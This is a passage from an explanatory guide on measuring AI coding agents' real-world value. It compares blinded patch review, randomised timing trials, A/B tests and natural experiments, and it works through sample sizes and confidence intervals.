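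A team can look for these problems by reading the records of failed runs. Suppose an agent resolves 120 of 200 tasks, and 20 of the 80 failures ended at the time limit. If the team reran only those 20 with more time, some would pass by luck because the agent got a second attempt. The team should instead rerun all 200 tasks with the new limit. If a time limit will apply in daily use, the test should keep it, since a tool that stops after ten minutes in daily use will fail on the same tasks.

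### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Cost and speed | Blinding | Who takes part | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded patch review | Reviewers' hours; easy to repeat for a new model | Reviewers don't know the author, but may guess | A few willing maintainers | Reviewers would accept the code |
| Randomised trial of tasks | Months; about $74,000 in pay for METR's first trial | None | Developers willing to do some work without AI | The tool saved those developers time |
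| Live A/B test | One or two weeks, but needs many users | Users don't choose their version | Random sample of existing users | The new version changed what users did |
| Natural experiment | Cheap, but depends on an outside event | None | People whose records name the model | The model changed whatever the records contain |

The insurance claims team could run a blinded review. It would mix 60 agent changes with 60 human ones, remove anything that reveals the author, and give them to its usual reviewers. If they accepted 45% of the agent's changes and 70% of the human ones, the 25-point gap would have a 95% interval from about 8 to 42 points, enough to show that the reviewers accept the agent's work less often.

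A timing trial would take much longer. METR's trial of 246 tasks had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on either side of its estimate. Halving that margin would take nearly 1,000 tasks, about four times as many, and a team running such a trial would probably have changed models before finishing it.
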